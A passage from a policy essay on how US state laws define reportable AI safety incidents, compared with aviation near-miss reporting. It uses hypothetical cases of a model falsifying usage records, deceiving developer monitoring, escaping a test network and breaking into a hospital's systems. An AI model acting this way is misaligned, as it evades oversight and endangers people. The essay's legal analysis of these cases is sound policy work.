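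Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". This condition incorporates the definition of catastrophic risk, including its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Suppose a model repeatedly falsifies its usage records to get more computing time, and nobody notices for a month. Two competent safety teams could disagree about whether this meets the condition. A few extra hours of computing could not hurt anyone, but evading a developer's control is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition, and a model that can do it for a trivial purpose could perhaps do it for a dangerous one.

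The Act also sets no baseline for measuring "increased" risk. A developer that has already concluded that its model is deceptive and dangerous could argue that another episode demonstrates no increase. A poor safety record could then reduce the number of reports, which would be perverse. A better reading would compare the risk with what it would have been if the model had not behaved this way.

### Why the 24-hour rule does not widen the definition

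If a developer discovers that a critical safety incident is about to kill or seriously injure someone, the Act shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours and requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Although this resembles a hazard-based duty, it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, so it changes the deadline and the recipient without adding to the events that developers must report.

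Suppose an engineer discovers at noon that the website assistant is inside a hospital's network and will delete the hospital's drug records that evening. The danger is imminent, but nobody has been hurt, so there is no critical safety incident and the 24-hour rule does not apply, unless the assistant has also deceived its developer in the way the fourth limb describes. The rule matters mainly when someone has already been harmed and others may be too.

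The committee's September analysis, however, uses a developer's discovery that its model helped develop a bioweapon as its example of an event that calls for immediate notice. Under the definition in the same document, that discovery would not be a critical safety incident if the weapon had not yet harmed anyone, again leaving aside deception of the developer.

### How the definition narrowed in 2025

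The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had proposed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, which the Governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 was meant to be lighter, but in July 2025 it defined an incident more broadly than the version the Legislature eventually passed. The committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the bill as it stood on 8 July and the amendments Wiener had agreed to by the hearing on 16 July.

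| Limb | Bill of 8 July | Agreed amendments, 16 July | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | No change | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm when the risk materialises, with a threshold of more than 100 people or $1 billion | Threshold lowered to more than 50 people | Same threshold, but a narrower list of conduct |
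| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | Death or bodily injury only |
| Deception | Deceptive techniques to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit them | No change | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Capability threshold | None | First time a threshold is attained | None |

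In July, the theft of a model's weights was an incident by itself, and so was a model's attempt to deceive its developer's monitoring. The definition of catastrophic risk was also wider in some respects. It covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident, so the thousand frauds would have counted together. It also included models that only assisted in a cyberattack, so the attack on the payments network would still have met the definition if a human had directed it.

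The fifth limb would have gone furthest. It covered the first time a model reached a "dangerous capability or catastrophic risk threshold" in the developer's own safety protocol, even if there was no harm, failed control or misbehaviour. If the developer of the website assistant had set a threshold for breaking into realistic networks, and the break-in on the practice machine showed that the assistant had reached it, the developer would have had 15 days to report.

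The committee explained that developers already used such thresholds. Google had announced that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The committee reasoned that thresholds show how developers judge risk, and that outside experts can test models against them. Since the amended bill would require developers to publish their thresholds, it seemed natural to require a report when a model crossed one.

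This part of the definition would have let developers set their own thresholds, so a cautious company with low thresholds might have reported more often than a reckless company with high ones. It was also unclear whether "for the first time" meant the first time each model reached a threshold or the first time any of the developer's models did. Under the second reading, a developer would not have had to report again if an update gave an older model the same capability.

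The committee approved the bill 9 to 0 despite renewed objections from the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists further amendments on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. The 5 September amendments added the harm condition for model weights, according to San Francisco Public Press. Because these last changes were substantial, the Assembly sent the bill back to the committee, which heard it again on 11 September. The Assembly passed it 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the amendments 29 to 8 on 13 September.

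The September analysis lists thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". One is to reduce "certain categories of critical safety incidents to those that actually result in harm". This describes the change to the first limb. It also loosely describes the change to the third, which had always required harm but no longer covered property damage. The list does not mention the removal of the fifth limb. The closest item is the merging of the definition of dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk.

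It is hard to tell who asked for the harm condition. At the hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said he had worked intensively with stakeholders, including the Governor's administration. He went through the main amendments but did not mention the change to reportable incidents. Adam Billen of Encode, another sponsor of the bill, said the final amendments came from negotiations with the administration and stakeholders over good-faith concerns about large developers.

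Wiener's communications director told San Francisco Public Press that the discussions had involved the Governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He added that Anthropic, which supported the bill, had provided technical assistance, and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet, an industry group. When the newspaper asked why the bill had been amended and who had made individual edits, Wiener's office said it could not answer.

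The committee reprinted much of a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association about the September version of the bill. The groups objected to the 15-day deadline because a developer might not know all the facts by then, and they called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive. They also wanted the bill to state that developers were not responsible for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified. They did not ask for a harm condition in the reprinted passages, perhaps because the September version already contained one.

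The legislators narrowed the July wording on model weights by requiring death or injury, which excludes serious thefts along with trivial ones. There was a reasonable case for some narrowing. The July wording set no minimum, so an employee who opened a file without the right clearance could have triggered a report. The fourth limb could also have applied to a trivial deception, but the legislators addressed that by requiring evidence of materially increased risk. They could have attached the same condition to stolen weights. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which studies threats to civilisation, told San Francisco Public Press that exfiltration should be a "huge red flag" because it makes the entire model insecure.

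The change also weakened the 24-hour rule, which the committee had added in July. Under the July version, a theft of model weights was an incident even if no one was hurt, so a developer that learned of a planned attack with the stolen model would have had 24 hours to warn the authorities. Under the final Act, the rule does not apply until the theft has led to an injury.

### Finding (m) and the definition

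The Legislature explains its reasons for SB 53 in findings at the start of the bill. In finding (m), it describes reports of critical safety incidents as a way to inform authorities promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". It adds that reporting enables the government to respond effectively "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" in frontier models and may threaten the public.

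The finished Act describes incident reports as a source of information about emerging capabilities, although it no longer contains the fifth limb, the only one that made a capability reportable. This would have been a fair description of the bill with that limb. But the findings in the committee's July amendments do not include the description, and the Legislature added it later, before the final vote.

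The definition would provide little of that information, as the five stages of the website assistant's case show. There is no critical safety incident when the assistant's capability is unobserved, or when an engineer observes it on the practice machine. When the assistant escapes the practice network, or enters the hospital's server and a technician stops it in time, a report is due only if all the conditions of the fourth limb are met. Once the wrong drug has harmed a patient, the third limb applies. If no earlier report was due, the Office of Emergency Services would learn that the assistant could break into hospitals only after that harm.

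The fourth limb offers some support for finding (m), because the ability to deceive a developer is a worrying advanced capability. But a model could develop other worrying capabilities, such as the ability to design a pathogen or shut down a power station, without ever deceiving its developer. A court might rely on the finding to give an unclear phrase such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" a broad reading, but it could hardly use it to remove the words "death or bodily injury" from the first and third limbs.

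Public accounts of the Act have sometimes followed the finding more closely than the definition. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* said the bill would give people an easy way to alert authorities if the technology "shows an ability to cause great harm". That may be true of the Act's whistleblower protections, but not of its duty to report incidents. Wharton's summary, *Developments in Accountable AI*, lists unauthorised tampering and loss of control among the reportable incidents without mentioning that they must cause death or injury. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final debate, is closer to the definition and refers to incidents "that have materialized".

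The Act provides some information about capabilities by other routes, including confidential summaries of large developers' assessments of the risks from internal use. Legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which could have been another check. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concluded that enforcement would therefore depend on whistleblowers and whatever incident reports the authorities could gather. An employee who thinks a new capability poses a specific and substantial danger to public safety may have legal protection for telling the Attorney General, even if the employer has no incident to report.

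## Definitions that turn on evidence of increased risk

SB 53 makes a model's deception of its developer reportable only if the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it applies that test to no other event. Two earlier texts, California's vetoed SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in 2025, built almost their whole definition around a similar test. Both covered listed kinds of events that showed a very serious harm had become more likely, even if nobody had been harmed yet.

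These definitions are hazard-based but narrower than the OECD's definition of a hazard, which covers anything that could plausibly lead to harm. They require an event that bears on how likely the harm is, so a danger that has been present and known all along does not qualify.

### SB 1047 and the RAISE Act of 2025

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as SB 1047 is formally called, defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm "by means of" one of four things:

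- a model autonomously engages in behaviour "other than at the request of a user";
- someone steals, misuses, accidentally releases or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or the weights escape;
- technical or administrative controls suffer a "critical failure";
- someone makes unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm.

The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. It included other harms of comparable severity too. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass".

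It is unclear what "by means of" refers to. The drafters probably meant that the incident itself had to be one of the four events. Read literally, though, the four items describe how the critical harm might come about, so any incident would qualify if it made, say, a future theft of weights more dangerous.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, removed this ambiguity. It defined a safety incident as either "a known incidence of critical harm" or one of four listed kinds of event, nearly the same as California's, that "provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of the same types or by a model's criminal conduct with no meaningful human intervention.

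The reference to harm that has already occurred was a late addition. The definition in the bill as introduced (New York State Senate, 2025) consisted only of the four kinds of event and the evidence test. If a paying customer had asked a model for help with a weapon and then killed 200 people, the developer could have argued that this was none of the four, because the model acted on request, the weights were secure, no control had failed and the customer was authorised to use the product.

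Under SB 1047 an incident had to increase the risk, whereas under New York's RAISE Act it had to provide evidence of an increased risk. Suppose the website assistant gets out of its practice network through a flaw that has been there for months. The escape may not make a disaster any more likely, since the assistant could have escaped last week and the developer will now repair the flaw. A strict reading of SB 1047 might therefore exclude it. But the escape is good evidence that the risk is higher than the developer had thought, so New York's wording is better suited to a capability that grew unnoticed.

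### How the two texts treat each kind of event

Autonomous behaviour that no user requested is a very large category. An assistant asked to repair a web page may install software, search old files and restart a server, none of which the user requested. The evidence test has to exclude nearly all such behaviour. It would presumably not exclude a break-in at a hospital, even if the assistant broke in to finish a customer's job, because the customer did not request the break-in.

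The rule on weights is the clearest improvement on SB 53, under which a theft is reportable only if it results in death or injury. Under both earlier texts, a developer would have had to report the theft of weights from a model known to give expert help with poisons, even if nobody was hurt. An employee opening a file without the right clearance would have counted as unauthorised access, but the developer would not have had to report it if it found no sign that the weights had gone any further. "Escape" seems to cover a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems.

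A "critical failure" of controls is harder to interpret. It could mean the total failure of a control, the failure of an important one, or a failure with serious consequences. The controls can be administrative, so releasing a model without a required safety review might qualify even if all the software worked.

The texts differed most on unauthorised use. SB 1047 covered it only where the use was "to cause or materially enable critical harm", while the RAISE Act covered any unauthorised use that met the evidence test. If someone acting out of curiosity used a stolen account to extract most of a recipe for a nerve agent, the RAISE Act's definition would fit more easily than SB 1047's.

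Neither text clearly covers the engineer's discovery that the website assistant can break into a practice machine. The discovery is evidence of increased risk, perhaps very good evidence. But the list of events excludes it however strong the evidence is, because the assistant was doing what the test required, no control failed, and nobody used the assistant without permission.

SB 1047 partly accounted for changes to systems after release by extending its duty to report to modified copies of a model under the developer's control, including copies with new tools, data or software. It would have covered the website assistant with its new memory function if the underlying model was large enough, but not a copy that a customer had modified and ran independently.

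### What New York and Illinois now make reportable

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and the legislature had agreed to amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The original Act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, which would also have been in March, so the 2025 definition was in force for a few weeks at most, if at all.

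The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals and replaces the whole article that contained the 2025 definition. The new article defines "critical safety incident" instead of "safety incident", using the same four limbs as California's definition. The reporting duty, codified in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

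The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a critical safety incident in exactly the words that New York now uses. The Governor of Illinois signed the act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). The table compares this definition with the two older texts.

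| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act of 2025 (repealed) | RAISE Act from 2027 and Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence test | "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm | "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm | "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", for deception only |
| Unrequested autonomous behaviour | Listed | Listed | "loss of control" if it causes "death or bodily injury"; deception of the developer if it meets the evidence test |
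| Theft or escape of weights | Listed | Listed | Only if it "results in death or bodily injury" |
| Failed controls | "critical failure" | "critical failure" of "any" control | Not listed |
| Unauthorised use | Only "to cause or materially enable critical harm" | Listed | Not listed |
| Harm that has occurred | Not listed separately | "known incidence of critical harm" | "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" |

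An event in a row marked "not listed" may still be reportable under another part of the definition. For example, unauthorised use can lead to the harm in the last row. But in New York and Illinois, an event that has harmed nobody is reportable only if the model has deceived its developer.

Some of New York's other changes broadened the law. The threshold for mass death or injury fell from 100 people to more than 50. The duty to report now applies to any frontier developer, whereas the 2025 Act applied only to those that had spent over $100 million on computing. However, the new definition of a frontier model no longer expressly includes distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of a larger one to reach similar capabilities. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and it applies only to large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New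 York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York exempts academic institutions and California does not.

The reporting deadline stayed at 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York reports now go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The core duties in Illinois begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

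New York's legislature also adopted, with small changes, SB 53's finding that incident reports help the government when "advanced capabilities emerge", but the same law repealed the definition better suited to that purpose. The new office may consider additional reporting requirements, and it could perhaps use this power to ask for reports of stolen weights or failed controls. A developer would no doubt reply that the legislature had just removed those events from the Act and that an office cannot restore them.

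### What counts as evidence, and who decides

None of these laws defines "demonstrable" or "material", but in ordinary usage they are different requirements. Evidence is demonstrable if the developer could show it to someone else, for example in logs or a reproducible test result. The word sets no minimum size for the increase in risk, so a tiny but well-documented increase might have been reportable under the RAISE Act of 2025. The current laws use "materially", which excludes tiny increases.

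The laws don't specify whether a "material" increase in risk is measured in relative or absolute terms. Suppose a failed control raises the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill 100 people from one in a million to two in a million. The risk doubles, but expected deaths rise by only 0.0001 a year. If another failure raises the chance from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, the risk grows by just a tenth, but expected deaths rise by 0.1 a year, a thousand times as much. In practice nobody can estimate these chances so precisely, so a developer would have to rely on cruder questions, such as whether the model is capable of the harm at all and how many other safeguards were still working.

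"Increased" also needs a baseline. A developer could compare the risk with the actual risk the day before, or with its own earlier estimate. The second comparison fits New York's 2025 wording better, because an event can provide evidence about a risk without changing it. That comparison would be easier to check if the developer had written its estimate down. SB 1047 would have required developers to send the Attorney General an annual assessment of the critical harms their models might cause, which could have served as a baseline.

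It is also unclear whether the risk should be assessed before or after a repair. If a developer closes a security hole within an hour, the risk may be lower that evening than it was before the incident. A test applied after the repair would exempt any developer that fixed its problems promptly, which legislators can't have intended. The risk should be judged as it stood when the event came to light.

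The developer first decides whether an incident must be reported. Under both older texts, the 72-hour reporting period began when the developer learned of the incident or learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. This seems to be an objective standard, so the period could begin even if a developer that knew such facts sincerely believed no incident had occurred. New York and Illinois have kept the phrase. A developer must explain why an incident qualifies when it reports one, but it does not have to explain or even record a decision not to report.

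Outside auditors could have checked decisions not to report. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as introduced each required an annual audit of compliance with the section that contained the duty to report, but New York dropped audits before the RAISE Act passed. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but they cover the section on safety frameworks, and the duty to report is in a different section. An auditor may look at how a developer identifies critical safety incidents, because the framework has to describe this, but doesn't have to decide whether the developer should have reported a particular event.

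### A failed filter and two honest developers

Suppose two developers each test a coding model on a network with a filter that blocks connections to the internet. One night a faulty update disables the filter at both companies, and the alarm does not go off. Each model can reach any public website for six hours, until an engineer at each company notices and restores the filter. The logs show that each model downloaded some programming manuals and did nothing else. The 2025 RAISE Act applies to both companies.

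Both agree that this was a critical failure of a technical control, and must decide whether it provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

The safety team at one company concludes that it has no reason to think a filter failure made 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage more likely. A mistake in an update caused the failure, which had nothing to do with the model, and the filter works again. Earlier tests also found that the model could not carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help, and when it had an opportunity to misbehave, it read manuals.

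The other team decides to report. Its risk assessment had assumed that the filter and the alarm would fail together about once in 10,000 nights, but they did so within the first 300. If the assumption had been right, the chance of a joint failure that early was about 3 per cent. The team also gives little weight to the model's good behaviour. A model that misused an open connection one night in 50 would still behave well on 98 per cent of such nights, so one night of good behaviour is little evidence that the model would never misuse one. The company also plans to test a more capable model behind the same filter next month.

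I find neither conclusion unreasonable.

The teams disagree about the baseline, since one compares the risk with last week's level and the other with its own written estimate. They also disagree about whether evidence of weak safeguards is enough when the model may not be capable of the harm. The Act doesn't resolve either disagreement, and it has no exception for good-faith mistakes about reporting, so a court that agreed with the second team could penalise the first.

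SB 1047 would have been even harder to apply, because the failure increased the risk for only six hours. Neither company has to report under current New York or Illinois law, because nobody was hurt and neither model deceived anyone.

### Whether the standard is too vague to enforce

Hochul made a version of this objection when she signed the RAISE Act. She wrote in her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She was writing about the bill in general, but the criticism fits the definition of a safety incident well. A company facing a $10 million penalty should be able to tell what the law requires, and the two safety teams could not. An Attorney General would also struggle to prove that a developer had broken the law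 if respectable experts would testify on both sides.

According to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, the AI Alliance Association, an industry group, had argued that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of their products, and critics had warned that a reporting bureaucracy would distract from existing safety work. A supporter of the bill replied that the state should protect people from AI harms before they occur. That is a good reason to have a hazard-based duty, but it does not make the duty in this bill clearer.

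A better reply is that the standard is vague only in some cases. Whether someone stole a model's weights is a question of fact, and if the developer's tests show that the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, few experts would deny that the theft increases the risk. The law could name such cases and apply the evidence test to the rest. It could also protect developers that record their reasons for not reporting, which would have helped the first safety team and given the authority a record to inspect.

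New York's amendments mostly reduced the number of events to which a vague test applies. "Materially increased catastrophic risk" is no more precise than "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk", and a developer must now also decide what counts as "deceptive techniques". Although there is now much less to clarify, the 2026 law creates an office that can make rules clarifying the test, a power the 2025 Act gave to no agency.

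SB 1047's duty to report was hazard-based, but its enforcement was weak because the main penalty was largely harm-based. That penalty, up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, applied only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that failed to report a harmless escape might have faced little more than a court order.

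## Near misses in aviation and malfunctions in medical devices

For decades, pilots, airlines and medical device makers have reported events that hurt nobody, and they rarely have to decide whether a risk has "increased". Air accident investigators look at how many defences remained between an event and an accident. In the United States, a device manufacturer considers what would probably happen if the same fault occurred again. Both judgements can be difficult, but neither requires comparing the risk with an earlier level.

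### Accidents, serious incidents and incidents

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, defines the main terms for its member states in Annex 13 to the convention that created it. Malta's accident investigation bureau reproduces part of the text in BAAI's *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*. An accident must happen between the time someone boards an aircraft intending to fly and the time everyone has got off, and it must have one of three results:

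- someone suffers a fatal or serious injury from being in the aircraft, touching it or standing in its jet blast;
- the aircraft suffers certain kinds of damage or structural failure;
- the aircraft goes missing, or nobody can reach it.

The definition of an aircraft accident is harm-based, with a fairly low threshold. *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident*, a British government page, lists most broken bones as serious injuries, along with any injury that leads to a hospital stay of more than 48 hours beginning within a week of the injury. A flight therefore counts as an accident if turbulence breaks one passenger's arm.

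In aviation, a serious incident is a near miss. *Definition of Accident & Serious Incident*, a paper by the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA), quotes Annex 13's test that the circumstances indicate "a high probability of an accident". According to a note in the Annex, reproduced in the reference entry *Serious Incident*, the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". ICAO thus separates what went wrong from what it led to, whereas the EU's AI Act combines them.

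Annex 13's third term, "incident", is much broader. The Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka's *Aircraft Accident and Incidents* gives its definition as any other occurrence connected with the operation of an aircraft that "affects or could affect the safety of operation". A wrong turn on a taxiway could qualify even if no other aircraft was near.

Investigators have made "high probability" more concrete, though the phrase sounds as vague as "materially increased risk". Hong Kong's accident investigation authority, the AAIA, first considers whether the event could credibly have become an accident. It then looks at which defences remained and how effective they were. If few or none remained, there may have been a high probability of an accident.

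Two near misses between airliners might involve the same distance but differ in how many defences against a collision remained. In one, the controller has noticed that the aircraft are converging and the warning systems in both cockpits are working, so several defences remain. In the other, the controller is busy, neither warning sounds, and the aircraft avoid a collision only by luck, because one pilot happens to look up in time.

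Compulsory reporting in the United States covers events near the top of this scale. An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, of any accident and of any serious incident on a fixed list, which includes in-flight fires and failures of the flight controls. The operator does not have to judge how likely an accident was, since an in-flight fire is reportable however quickly the crew put it out. Less serious events and ongoing hazards mostly reach the government through a voluntary channel created in response to a crash in 1974.

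### Two flights on the same approach

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, on instruments. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that minimum altitude applied. The aircraft hit a mountaintop and everyone on board died.

Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way, narrowly missed the mountaintop and landed successfully, according to the NTSB investigation described in NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies the airline as United and dates the incident to October 1974. United told its own pilots about it, but there was no system for passing detailed warnings to pilots at other airlines.

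In Annex 13's terms, the October flight was presumably a serious incident and the December flight was an accident. Both involved the same misunderstanding and called for the same remedy, which was to make clear to crews when they could descend. A harm-based reporting duty would not have required a report until the December flight crashed.

A hazard-based duty would have been enough only if somebody had also recognised that any crew could have the same misunderstanding and warned the other airlines within six weeks. That seems achievable, since NASA's analysts now screen each report within five working days, which would have left about five weeks to issue a warning. But the crew or the airline would first have had to send a report, and in 1974 they had good reason to hesitate, because an account of how they nearly flew into a mountain could also have been evidence that they had broken the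 rules.

### Why pilots report to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. The FAA can also fine pilots and suspend their licences, and it recognised that this enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

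Anyone may send a report to ASRS. Most reports come from pilots, but controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators also contribute. The FAA's official guidance, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), invites reports of "actual or potential" deficiencies in aviation safety, so a pilot can report a confusing chart before anyone has misread it. ASRS is broader than Annex 13's definition of a serious incident because it accepts reports of standing conditions as well as events.

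NASA handles a report in several steps:

1. It records the date and time of receipt. Two analysts then read the report and decide how urgent it is.
2. They pick out any report of a crime, which goes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and any report of an accident, which goes to the NTSB and the FAA. NASA does not remove the names from these reports first.
3. An analyst may telephone the person who sent the report to clear up details.
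4. NASA returns the identification strip, the part of the form that contains the person's name and address, and keeps no copy. The stamped strip is the reporter's proof of having filed.
5. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the reporter or other people involved. They select some reports for full analysis, combine those about the same event and put the resulting records in a public database. NASA then destroys the originals.

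The reports are confidential but not anonymous when they arrive, so an analyst can ask a pilot what the controller said. The FAA stated in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

### Protection from penalties, and its exceptions

Reporters get two kinds of protection. The FAA promises not to seek their reports from NASA or use them in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as radar records, it can still investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule. But it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of the following conditions hold:

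- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot to have committed another violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she became aware of it or should have.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 500 feet too high. She reports it to NASA that evening, and a month later the FAA opens a case based on radar data. The FAA may record a violation, but she can keep flying if she produces the stamped strip from her report. The strip would not protect her if she had climbed deliberately to save fuel or if the climb had caused a collision.

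The ten-day limit gives pilots a reason to report before they know whether the regulator has noticed. Excluding accidents is also sensible, because investigators will hear about them anyway. The government gives up some penalties for honest mistakes in exchange for information it would probably not get otherwise. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms, and reporting to NASA does not replace any mandatory report.

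### Alerts and volume

If a report describes a danger that someone could correct, NASA can alert the organisation responsible, but it cannot order anyone to fix the problem. It sends time-critical information as an Alert Bulletin and less urgent information as a For Your Information notice. NASA also discusses some of these alerts in a monthly teleconference with the FAA and others.

The notices often concern mundane problems. In 2023 NASA sent Los Angeles International Airport a notice about its taxiway markings and signs. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but it agreed to enlarge a painted X on the pavement and move it so that pilots would not mistake the area for an active taxiway. Another notice led the FAA to find that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait.

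NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 106,087 reports in 2023. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, NASA planned for about 126,000 reports a year and estimated that processing them would cost roughly $3 million. Airlines would forward 107,100 of those reports, or 85 per cent, from their internal reporting systems. According to NASA's April 2026 anniversary newsletter, monthly intake "generally" exceeds 10,000 reports, although the same issue lists 8,846 for February.

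NASA issued 36 alerts that February, about one for every 246 reports, which gives some idea of how much its analysts read for each alert. Many of the other reports still contribute to research or to the monthly newsletter, in which pilots read about one another's mistakes.

### Whether the reports have prevented accidents

NASA credits ASRS with contributing to several major safety improvements. One is crew resource management, which trains crews to share work and catch one another's errors. Another is the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars pilots from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. A third is the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry.

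These are the programme's claims about itself, and NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents it has prevented is "unknowable". Airline flying has become much safer since 1976, but engines, weather radar, flight simulators and ground-proximity warnings have also improved, so it would be very hard to isolate the effect of the reports. The best evidence comes from small cases like the painted X, where it is possible to trace a hazard from a report to a repair, but not to show that the repair prevented a crash.

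The reports are also a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. The FAA says that some people don't know about ASRS, that motivation to report varies between groups, and that people may not report events they think are minor. Reporters also make mistakes. For example, flight data recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. Some people may report mainly to reduce their blame for a violation, although the FAA thinks this is becoming less common. NASA notes in *New Year's Resolutions* (2026) that it does not verify the reports.

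Twice as many reports about a runway therefore don't show that it has become twice as dangerous, since an airline may have told its pilots to report more often. The reference entry *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating the reports as a statistically valid dataset, but accepts that they are very useful for identifying problems. The distinction also matters for AI, because one well-described failure can reveal a danger even if nobody knows how common it is.

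### The helicopter route at Washington

Collecting near-miss data achieves little if nobody acts on it, as a recent accident shows. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines flight collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was on a published route that crossed the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying along the river's eastern shore at the route's recommended maximum altitude of 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet from an airliner landing there.

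Many near misses preceded the collision. In Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the NTSB's chairwoman presented the Board's analysis of records from January 2018 to February 2025. The Board counted 4,067 occasions on which an aeroplane and a helicopter on one of two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other, and 348 on which they came within 500 feet. The magazine FLYING reported that an earlier analysis had found over 15,000 close encounters between October 2021 and December 2024, 85 of them extremely close. The totals differ so much partly because the number of near misses depends on how close two aircraft must come for the encounter to count as one.

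According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*, an airliner once abandoned its landing after coming within 200 feet of a helicopter. Air traffic control staff then formed a working group, which recommended that the FAA move or remove the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither. Its rules required an annual review of helicopter route charts, but it could not show the NTSB that anyone had reviewed the chart for this route.

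The NTSB listed the failures to evaluate the available data and to act on recommendations as part of the accident's probable cause. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) also criticises the Army for taking only a limited part in safety reporting systems and not monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports. Army safety staff therefore didn't recognise that their helicopters often flew too high and too close to other aircraft.

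The control tower had a similar difficulty with its automatic conflict alerts. The alert is audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the collision. It looks and sounds the same whether two aircraft are about to collide or are already flying apart, and Homendy cites research by Allendoerfer and colleagues (2007) in which 81 to 87 per cent of alerts were nuisance alerts. The NTSB recommended alerts that vary with the severity of the conflict. Recipients of AI hazard reports would also need some way to rank them.

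They would also need to know who could act on a report. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing regulators could address many of the risks that an AI reporting system uncovers, and that reviewing their powers would show where new powers are needed. The Washington collision suggests that having the power to act is not enough. The FAA could have closed the route at any time, but did so only after the accident, within weeks.

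### If the malfunction were to recur

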